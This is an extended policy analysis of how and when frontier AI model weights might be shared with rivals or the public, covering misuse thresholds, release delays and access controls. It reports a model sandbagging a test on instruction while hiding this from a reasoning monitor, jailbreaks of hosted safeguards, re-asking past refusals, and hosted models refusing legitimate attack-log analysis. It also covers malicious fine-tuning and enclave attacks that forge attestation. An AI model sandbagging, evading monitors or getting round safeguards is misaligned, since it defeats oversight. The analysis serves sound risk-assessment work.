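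*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a similar route through quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that they fit on consumer hardware. It also cites an estimate that the price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If anything like that pace continues, individuals may be able to run a model that only a company could run when it was released a few years earlier. Because a release can't be undone, the decision has to take future hardware into account.

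Training also gets cheaper, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more groups could eventually build something like the March model themselves, even if the leader never shared it. Pilz, Heim and Brown also describe a performance effect, in which the same improvements let the biggest spenders build better models than before, so the leader can stay ahead while its older capabilities spread.

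Lack of skill is harder to overcome than lack of hardware. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find serious flaws in widely used software, but Webster points out that a team of security experts with a great deal of computing power had been operating it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing possible attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A group might have plenty of time and money but lack the laboratory experience to use a correct answer about a pathogen. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, noted in an early overview of open models that many potential users lack the data and computing power to adapt them.

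There is some evidence that attackers get past these barriers. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. But this is weak evidence that the hackers needed the model, since they might have managed with other tools.

Hardware and skill requirements narrow the gap between the two policies but don't close it. They hardly restrain a rival government under either policy. They do reduce the number of other people who benefit from an open release, so the real figure for opportunists is below q on the first day and rises as hosting gets cheaper. After a transfer, the same barriers would apply to anyone who obtained a leaked copy.

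### Do older open models already do the same job?

A strong objection to this counting is that withholding a model achieves little if older open models can already do what it does. In Commey's terms, the opportunists' rate would be high and even a frontier model would add little for them. Mythos became the main test case because Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to a consortium of eleven organisations (by The Decoder's count in *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*).

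Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, tested the objection for the security company AISLE. He isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small, cheap models, most of them open. All eight spotted a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Results varied on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. One open model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole problem in a single attempt, while another labeled the code secure.

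R Street Institute's *Model Panic* concludes broadly from this work that Anthropic controlled access to one model while the capability spread within weeks. It says the researchers coordinated several free models in parallel against the same code. Fort's published tests were narrower, mostly single questions to one model at a time about code he had already isolated. He states that they do not show open models finding and exploiting such flaws on their own.

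Isolating the code removes much of the difficulty. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the cheaper models succeeded only with detailed context, such as which code to look at and what kind of weakness to look for. Fort's own follow-up supports this objection. When he showed each of six models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code three times, only GPT-OSS-120b recognised every time that the flaw was gone. Someone using the others would have had to check many false alarms.

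*Needles and haystacks*, from Semgrep, another security company, tested models under somewhat more realistic conditions by giving them the whole file. None of the five models produced a completely correct finding on the OpenBSD flaw in eight attempts each. Three were leading closed models on general sale. So open models may have been no worse than the closed ones most people could buy, but neither kind matched what Anthropic says Mythos did.

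Both companies sell security products built around whatever model is available, so they have an interest in the view that the system matters more than the model. Fort argues this openly, and his company's record of finding real flaws without Mythos supports the argument to some extent. His tests suggest that a skilled team with older open models can already do much of the analysis. The weights of a stronger model would mainly let that team search large amounts of code and build working attacks with less human help. Unskilled users would gain the most from this, because they have no expert to isolate the code for them.

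### Selected recipients first, the public later

A developer can also stage the release, giving the model first to people who will use it defensively and publishing it later. Commey's framework gives the chance that this works, meaning that a recipient finishes its protective work, such as finding and patching flaws, before sophisticated adversaries get a substitute and before the weights become public.

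Suppose recipients finish at a rate μ per year. The chance that one finishes at about time t is proportional to μ·exp(−μt), and the chance that the adversaries still have no substitute at that moment is exp(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment until the release date τ gives

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, so recipients take a little under five months on average, and λ is still 0.95. A three-month head start then succeeds 42 per cent of the time, six months 60 per cent and a year 70 per cent. A longer head start adds almost nothing, because the chance of success can never exceed μ/(μ + λ), or 72 per cent. In the other 28 per cent of cases, the adversaries find a substitute before the recipient has finished, however late the public release. With slow recipients (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ = 4), a full year succeeds only 11 per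 cent of the time.

A lagged release already gives defenders a head start of this kind if they could use the model while it was current. By December, paying customers would have had access to the March model for nine months, which under the formula means a 67 per cent chance of patching in time. This assumes that they can do the work through hosted access. When an AI agent broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial hosted models refused to analyse records of the attack, apparently because the records contained real attack commands. The company's staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. For some tasks, defenders may need the weights, or at least a provider willing to lift its restrictions for them.

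The formula also models one representative recipient. Commey's baseline assumes that a selected group has about half the defensive reach of the whole public, since a few large companies will not cover every neglected piece of software. If a recipient leaks the weights to an adversary, the head start shrinks further. Commey leaves out leaks, but a leak rate can be added to λ. A rate of 0.5 a year lowers the chance of success over a one-year head start from 70 to 62 per cent. The drop is modest because most recipients finish within months.

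No comparable protection exists against a biological weapon, because people's bodies can't be patched in five months. Pilz and colleagues note that biotechnology may favour attackers so strongly that even having better models does not help defenders enough. For biological weapons, μ is close to zero, and so is the value of the head start.

If the rival government is among the early recipients, it gets the model without waiting, so no defender can finish before the rival has it. A leader planning both a transfer and an open release would do better to let defenders work first, then give the rival the weights, then publish them. The same formula applies to the transfer, with τ as the date the rival receives the model.

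The Manhattan Institute proposes that American laboratories publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation, in return for legal protection when they cooperate on security. Businesses could then plan around the releases. Commey would tie publication to evidence that defenders have acted, such as tested patches and protected systems. An evaluation of the model would not check whether hospitals and power companies had installed their patches, so a laboratory could pass it and publish on schedule before those defenders were ready.

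## Can a model one generation old still be dangerous?

A model one generation old is usually still dangerous by its developer's own classification. OpenAI has treated its leading models as a high risk in biology since July 2025 and in hacking since February 2026, so the March model from the earlier example would probably carry both labels when its successor replaced it. But some of these labels have much better evidence behind them than others, and their consequences depend on whether the model stays on its developer's servers or someone else holds its weights.

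### How developers set misuse thresholds

A misuse threshold is a capability level at which a developer or evaluator says a model could materially help cause serious harm. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The two levels that trigger special protections are High and Critical.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classes a model as High in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without a person. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems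 without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could help make novel weapons capable of far more damage than past catastrophes, and the typical user Anthropic has in mind is a moderately funded team with expert support. The two thresholds are therefore close to OpenAI's High and Critical levels in biology, respectively. Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but it still kept the model from general release because of its hacking ability.

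The definitions also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated CB-2, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Two months earlier, Anthropic had judged that its Mythos 5 model fell short of CB-2, but that judgement does not automatically apply to models it assessed under the new wording.

### Precaution and demonstration

A developer may place a model at a given risk level because tests showed that it has the capability, or as a precaution because tests could not rule the capability out. In July 2025, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer, as its first High model in biology as a precaution. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had similarly released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May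 2025 because it could not rule out the risk. OpenAI's first High classification in cybersecurity, for the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, was also precautionary.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September it had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In one test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and ordinary research tools but no advice. After 29 hours it broke into a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual defences, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

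Astra's classification depends partly on a judgement about how well defended a system must be to count as hardened, because OpenAI's definition requires success against "many hardened" systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, recorded successful attacks on real browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

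OpenAI's High classification of Astra in biology is still precautionary, as ChatGPT agent's was more than a year earlier. Astra passed OpenAI's warning line, which is based on expert performance, on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may have become too easy to tell current models apart. It adds that laboratory trials with people might eventually show that the High classification was wrong. Astra did not pass the warning line on any of the four tests for the Critical level.

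This makes it hard to use the labels to choose a release date. Once the tests are too easy, a developer can no longer show that a new model is below High, so that model and every later one get the label. OpenAI therefore released its first High model in biology when it could no longer show that its models were safe in this respect. The models may have become dangerous later, or may not be dangerous yet.

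The tests can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might bring out more ability. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it would do this unprompted, but it makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

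### Counting back from December 2026

The table below shows which models a leader would have shared on 1 December 2026 under each of four delays. It covers OpenAI and Anthropic, whose thresholds are described above, and uses the classifications in the companies' system card for each model. It omits Google, whose Gemini 3 Pro was also among the strongest models in December 2025, because Google has its own set of thresholds.

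| Delay | Leading models at that date | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (June 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview; GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview: protections for CB-1, judged below CB-2. GPT-5.5: High | Mythos Preview: no formal level, but withheld from general release. GPT-5.5: High |
| 12 months (December 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5; GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Opus 4.5: stricter protections, as for Opus 4. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: High | Opus 4.5: no formal level. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: below High |
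| 18 months (June 2025) | Claude Opus 4; OpenAI o3 | Opus 4: stricter protections as a precaution. o3: below High | Opus 4: no formal level. o3: below High |
| 24 months (December 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; OpenAI o1-preview | Sonnet: ordinary protections. o1-preview: Medium | Sonnet: no formal level. o1-preview: Low |

Even the oldest row contains capable models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2024 models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions. When a model is below a threshold, its developer has judged that it offers limited help, usually because answering questions well is only part of making a weapon.

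The date when developers first applied each label determines the shortest delay that would have kept a released model below that label, and when a fixed delay would become too short.

| Threshold | First model at that level | Shortest delay on 1 December 2026 | When a 12-month delay releases it | When a 24-month delay releases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's precursor to CB-1 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Just over 18 months | May 2026 | May 2027 |
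| OpenAI High, biology | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | About 16½ months | July 2026 | July 2027 |
| OpenAI High, cyber | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | About 10 months | February 2027 | February 2028 |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About 3 months | September 2027 | September 2028 |

OpenAI had not classified any model as Critical in biology when it released Astra, so no delay was needed to stay below that level. Anthropic's June judgement on Mythos 5 implies that no delay was needed to stay below CB-2 either, at least as Anthropic then defined it.

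A 12-month delay thus keeps released models below OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity in December 2026, but only for another two months. A 24-month delay keeps them below every threshold in the table until May 2027. If a government fixes the delay, the models it releases will keep getting more capable and will eventually pass any fixed threshold. To stay below a threshold, a government has to keep lengthening the delay, or wait until defences are good enough to justify raising the threshold.

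The American government's behaviour is another reason to doubt that six months is long enough. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that officials asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities, and then asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while the government assessed the model. Both companies have since released those models more widely, with safeguards. Under a six-month delay, the models' weights would become public around the turn of the year.

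### How much one generation changes

A rule based on generations would do worse than one based on months if the successor were only slightly better. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2, which found 14.4 per cent more software flaws on one of the company's tests, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Mythos 5.1 therefore found about 87 per cent as many flaws as its successor on that test, and a leader that shared it on the day it became one generation old would share a model close to the frontier.

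Astra's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was much larger. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. In OpenAI's own test of attacks on the kinds of software that confine AI agents, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one. Keeping Sol back for one generation would have made a real difference to the leader's advantage but less difference to safety, because Sol is still in the High category.

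OpenAI has treated a hacking model as less sensitive once a newer one has replaced it, but still too sensitive for the public. When it gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers in November, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to everyone in Daybreak Red, its access programme for approved security professionals, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. The older model remained on OpenAI's servers.

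A hacking model gets safer with age in one respect. OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Once the maintainers have fixed a flaw, an older model can no longer exploit it on any machine that has installed the update. Many machines, including old routers and hospital equipment, never install it and so remain at risk. Knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen doesn't tend to become outdated in the same way, which is a reason to set the delay separately for biology.

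### A simulated attack on a company network

Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) show how quickly one of these capabilities can change. AISI built a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. It also designed an attack on the network, called "The Last Ones", that takes 32 steps from the first foothold to the end. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Models attempt it on their own, using up to 100 million tokens.

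Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps in AISI's tests. Mythos Preview, announced two months later, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of AISI's multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A policy based on age would treat Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as nearly the same, although only Mythos Preview finished.

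The test network is easier to attack than a well-run real one because it has no staff trying to stop the intruder, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. Finishing the exercise shows that a model can sustain a long attack against weak defences, which many small organisations have but a bank probably does not.

Open models had not got nearly as far by July 2026. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Based partly on this result and partly on tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI estimates that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It gives more weight to its 70 shorter exercises, which range from problems for a technically minded beginner to work for someone with ten years' experience.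 AISI did not tune the open models for best performance, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly.

If the gap had stayed at four to seven months, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. Evidence from July cast doubt on that forecast. Just before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI tested the model on a benchmark that gives it known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). It still beat GLM-5.2, previously the best open model.

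### What a laboratory trial found

The best direct evidence on whether AI helps novices with biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). Over the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together represented a demanding virology procedure. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet.

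The main result was null. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making novices anywhere from a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely.

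Nine successes among 153 people are too few to support strong conclusions. If AI doubled the completion rate from 6 to 12 per cent, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, by the usual sample-size formula. The trial makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but a moderate effect is still possible and would matter greatly if many people tried.

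The trial is also directly relevant to the lag table, because it tested models from the generation that first received precautionary High labels in biology. These models are 16 to 18 months old, so a cautious leader might consider releasing them. The null result gives some support for doing so, and it suggests that the labels were premature.

This evidence is much less reassuring about newer models. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed transcripts of the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. To the extent that novices failed because of wrong advice, a more accurate model could help them, though it might not help much if they failed only because they lacked laboratory skills. Astra scored 56 per cent on a set of practical virology questions on which experts average 22 per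 cent, but such scores do not show how well a novice could use its answers.

### Why the same threshold binds differently

When a hosted model crosses a threshold, its developer has to improve the safeguards. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its newest model by six weeks because the filters that detect misuse were not good enough. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic could meet the threshold's condition with more work.

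Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without the safeguards. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, and Fable is open to everyone only because it has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When a request to Fable 5.2 triggers these protections, an earlier Opus model answers instead. If Anthropic published the weights, nobody would have to run those protections, so Fable's safety record with the public would be little evidence of how safe the release was.

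Hosting also lets a company discover misuse that its filters missed. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned their accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

An older hosted model may have weaker defences of its own. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol because attackers have had more time to design tricks that work on earlier models, but any older model will have the same disadvantage. A provider can at least put its newest filters in front of an old model it hosts, which nobody can do for a published copy.

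The released weights are also more capable than a hosted user sees. On a test of hard-to-find laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 per cent as released, or 90 per cent if every question it refused to answer counts as correct. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper limit, and it is the better guide to what someone might get after training away the refusals.

The High threshold in biology and CB-1 concern novices, while Critical and CB-2 concern experts. A rival state's laboratories already employ trained virologists, so its scientists would be more interested in a model at the expert level, which a model one generation old in December 2026 had probably not reached in biology. Giving that state the weights would raise the risk from novices mainly if a copy leaked, while an open release would raise it immediately.

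The case for a transfer is weaker in cybersecurity. A state hacking agency already has skilled people, but it could use a model at OpenAI's High level to attack many more targets at once. The Critical level covers abilities that even a good agency would value. Astra, the first model at that level, was three months old on 1 December. A leader that shares each model when its successor arrives would therefore share a Critical model as soon as something replaces Astra.

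### Worst-case tests of open weights

A developer can test how dangerous a determined misuser could make a model before releasing its weights. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, using a method that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) calls malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers trained the model further to make it as capable as possible at dangerous tasks. For biology, they rewarded it for solving relevant problems with a web browser, and for cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions.

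The modified gpt-oss still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High level in both fields. It may have slightly increased the biology capability available from open models, but the researchers did not think it advanced the frontier much. OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results. By then its closed ChatGPT agent already had the High label in biology, so the company was deliberately releasing a model weaker than its best.

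This test is a better basis for a decision than the model's age, because it measures the model in the state a misuser would have it in. But the result holds only for the methods of 2025. Somebody may find a better way to train gpt-oss for harm, or connect it to tools that did not exist then, and nobody can withdraw the weights. OpenAI also chose the tests and the passing mark for its own product, which is a good reason for an outside body to repeat the tests.

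Later tests of open models have mostly found few refusals to remove. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's shorter exercises, but testers got past this by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of the attack work that UK AISI and CAISI requested, according to The Decoder. Testers could therefore see much of what these models could do without retraining the models, though training might still have improved their scores.

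### Do comparable open models settle the matter?

People who favour open release can reply that only marginal risk counts, meaning the risk a release adds, and that this is low when comparable models are already public. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* credits the argument to Kapoor and colleagues, who also stress that open models are easy to customise and hard to monitor. The reasoning is sound, but whether it justifies a given release depends on the model and the capability.

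Publishing an American model from March 2026 would help criminals somewhat with long attacks but little with other hacking, unless the model was unusually strong for its date. GLM-5.2 was close behind the March model on short exercises, and Kimi K3 has since done better at building attacks.

Publishing a model like Mythos Preview in July would have given everyone a large new capability, judging by the gap at the time between Kimi K3's score and the American average. A leader using a fixed delay of eight months would have released Mythos Preview in December without having to check whether that gap had closed.

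Anyone planning such a release should also consider whether open substitutes will keep coming. In June the co-founder of Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, predicted that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. In July ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagined what Beijing would do with such a model. Three of its writers put the chance that Beijing would let the company publish the weights much as usual at 20, 35 and 45 per cent. Ding and Anderson report that Beijing has since drafted a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft and the companies' own cutbacks make a Chinese open release of such a model look less likely than it did.

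Nobody has published an estimate of the gap in biology comparable to AISI's for hacking, and AISI warns against using its figure for other capabilities. A developer that relies on marginal risk in biology would have to run the comparison itself, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, with the safeguards removed from its own model and the substitutes.

Small increases in capability can also add up. Suppose each release is only 10 per cent more capable, on some scale, than the best open model before it. Every developer could truthfully say that its own release added little, but after ten releases the best open model would be about 2.6 times as capable as at the start. A regulator that compares each release only with last month's best open model will miss this. It could instead compare each release with a fixed baseline, but it would then sometimes block a release whose own effect was negligible.

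How much a government would gain from being given an older model depends partly on which unpublished models it can already get. When Tencent and Moonshot reduce a model's hacking ability before publishing it, Chinese officials may still be able to get the stronger version. Comparing an old American model with Chinese open releases would then overstate what a transfer would give Beijing. The comparison would still be right for criminals who can only download what the companies publish.

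## Can conditions be attached, or access withdrawn?

The leading country can attach conditions to any model it shares, but it can enforce them only as far as it controls the machines that run the model. It could let the rival's officials use the model on servers in its own territory, or on machines in the rival's country that keep the weights encrypted. It could instead hand over an ordinary copy of the weights with a signed agreement, or publish the weights under a licence.

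| Form | See use? | Limit use? | Block retraining? | Trace a leak? | End access? | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader's servers** | Yes, request by request | Yes, with filters and caps that some users will get round | Yes, though the recipient can distil the answers | Partly, from account records | Yes, within hours | Close the accounts |
| **Locked hardware in the rival's country** | Only what the approved software reports | Yes, while the lock holds | Yes, while the lock holds | Partly, if each copy carries a mark | Yes, unless the rival has extracted the weights | Stop renewing the keys |
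| **Plain weights under an agreement** | No | Only by promise | No | Partly, if the mark survives | No | Withhold later models |
| **Public weights under a licence** | No | Only where a court can reach the user | No, though some safeguards slow it down | No, since everyone has the same file | No | Sue |

### Hosting on the leader's servers

A company that hosts a model can set limits by subject, as well as monitor users and cap their requests. Anthropic's Fable models pass sensitive requests to an older model, which for Fable 5, released in June 2026, was Claude Opus 4.8. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Pulls Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Models* (2026) reports that requests about distillation also triggered the switch, and that Anthropic said the switch happened in fewer than five per cent of sessions. A leader could similarly give a rival's hospitals a strong model for medicine while a weaker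 one handled anything that resembled hacking.

The programs that sort these requests, called classifiers, sometimes block harmless requests and allow harmful ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets past the boundary usually gains only harmless help. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to protect any model completely against jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing safeguards. The worst kind, a universal jailbreak, would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. Nobody had reported one for Fable 5 by the end of June, but a rival's intelligence service could search for longer and with more people than most attackers can. If it found one and the provider noticed, the provider could give every user a new classifier at the same time.

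The recipient cannot retrain a hosted model without the provider's help, because it never has the weights. Distillation, which means training another model on the hosted model's answers, is harder to stop. A provider can look for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions, but a ministry with thousands of staff could collect useful answers through what looks like ordinary work.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

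The June release also showed how quickly a government can have a hosted model switched off. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a less restricted version, to a small group of vetted defenders. On 12 June, the company received an export-control order from the Commerce Department requiring it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

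Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had a script message Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. The model last replied just before 9:58 pm, and a minute later the script got an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8 instead. The worldwide shutdown had taken less than five hours, and Anthropic's other models kept working.

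The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it suggests that the order did little to keep these capabilities from attackers.

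On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Reports relayed in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put the number at around 100. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. Foreign partners had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated wider access.

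The government got new conditions in return. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It promised officials earlier access to new models for testing, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). A provider can tighten the terms on a hosted model after launch. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order could at most have stopped new downloads from the company's own site.

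Cutting off a rival government could do far more harm than this case did. Fable 5 was three days old, so few customers depended on it, and they could fall back on Opus 4.8. If a rival had relied on a hosted model for two years to run its tax system or hospitals, a shutdown would hurt far more. That would make the threat stronger, but the leader might hesitate to carry it out. Singling out the rival would also be easier, because the provider would know which accounts belonged to its ministries. But it would not know about officials who used the public service under false names or bought access through a company in another country. A shutdown could not recover answers the rival had already saved, so a government that expected to be cut off would collect material for distillation early.

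The legal basis for the order is disputed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the authority plausible. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving a foreigner the weights probably counts as an export, but letting a foreigner query the model may not, since the user never sees the underlying technology. A leader could avoid the question by including a right to suspend service in the transfer contract.

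### Locked hardware inside the rival's territory

A rival might refuse to send its requests abroad, and the leader might refuse to hand over weights that anyone can read. Locked machines are the compromise. Some processors can run software in a secure enclave, a protected area that keeps data encrypted in memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. Cloud companies use enclaves to assure customers that their data is private. As Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains, an enclave can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that it really ran the code the customer wanted. For a model transfer, the leader would use this the other way round, to protect its weights from the rival that owns the machine:

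1. The leader encrypts the weights and sends them to approved machines in the rival's country.
2. When a machine starts, its processor computes a fingerprint of the software it is about to run and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The leader's server checks the signature and the fingerprint remotely. If both are right, it sends the enclave the key that decrypts the weights.
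4. That key expires after a fixed period, and the machine must pass the check again to get another.

The approved software could filter requests, block retraining and report how much work each machine had done. To end access, the leader would stop issuing keys. If each key lasted a week, the rival could keep using the model for up to a week afterward. Shorter-lived keys would end access sooner, but a broken cable could then leave the rival's hospitals without the model within hours. The machines would also need a clock that their owner could not turn back.

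Inspectors could also count locked machines. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* criticises the June order, arguing that export controls depend on physical chokepoints, where officials can track goods by serial number, and that software has none. Weights that work only on 500 registered machines would have such a chokepoint for as long as the lock held.

Researchers have already broken locks of this kind. In October 2025 they disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the latest enclaves from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker takes control of the machine's operating system and fits a small, cheap device between a memory chip and its slot. The attack itself takes minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how the researchers forged an attestation that passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust. They also ran work for AI processors outside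 the enclave while still passing Nvidia's check.

A rival with this technique could make an ordinary computer pass for an approved one. The leader's server would accept it and send the decryption key, and the rival could then copy the decrypted weights. The copy would still work after the key expired.

Intel and AMD both regard attacks like this, which insert hardware into the machine, as outside what their enclaves protect against, and AMD planned no update. That is reasonable when a cloud company holds the machines, because it guards its own buildings and has a reputation to lose. A government that holds the machines on its own territory is the hardest case because it controls the building, the power supply and the network. It can keep inspectors out, buy identical chips to practise on and spend months on one machine. It also needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently had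 a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

Banks use stronger protection for their encryption keys, keeping them in sealed devices that erase themselves when opened, but nobody has publicly shown that this works for racks of AI processors held by a hostile state. The leader could station guards at the site, though the host could expel them. Attestation and expiring keys are both established commercial tools, but using them together to hide a valuable model from a state that owns the hardware is untested. Protecting an older model is easier, because the protection has to last only until the rival has built or found an equally good one.

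### Plain weights under an agreement

Once the rival has readable weights, the leader learns about their use only from spies, defectors or visible effects. It can still try to make leaks traceable by giving each recipient a slightly different copy. It could change many of the weights by tiny amounts in a secret pattern, or train the model to give a strange answer to a secret question, then check for the pattern or the answer if a copy appeared online. Thirty-two marks, each present or absent, can distinguish more than four billion copies, so the number of recipients is no obstacle.

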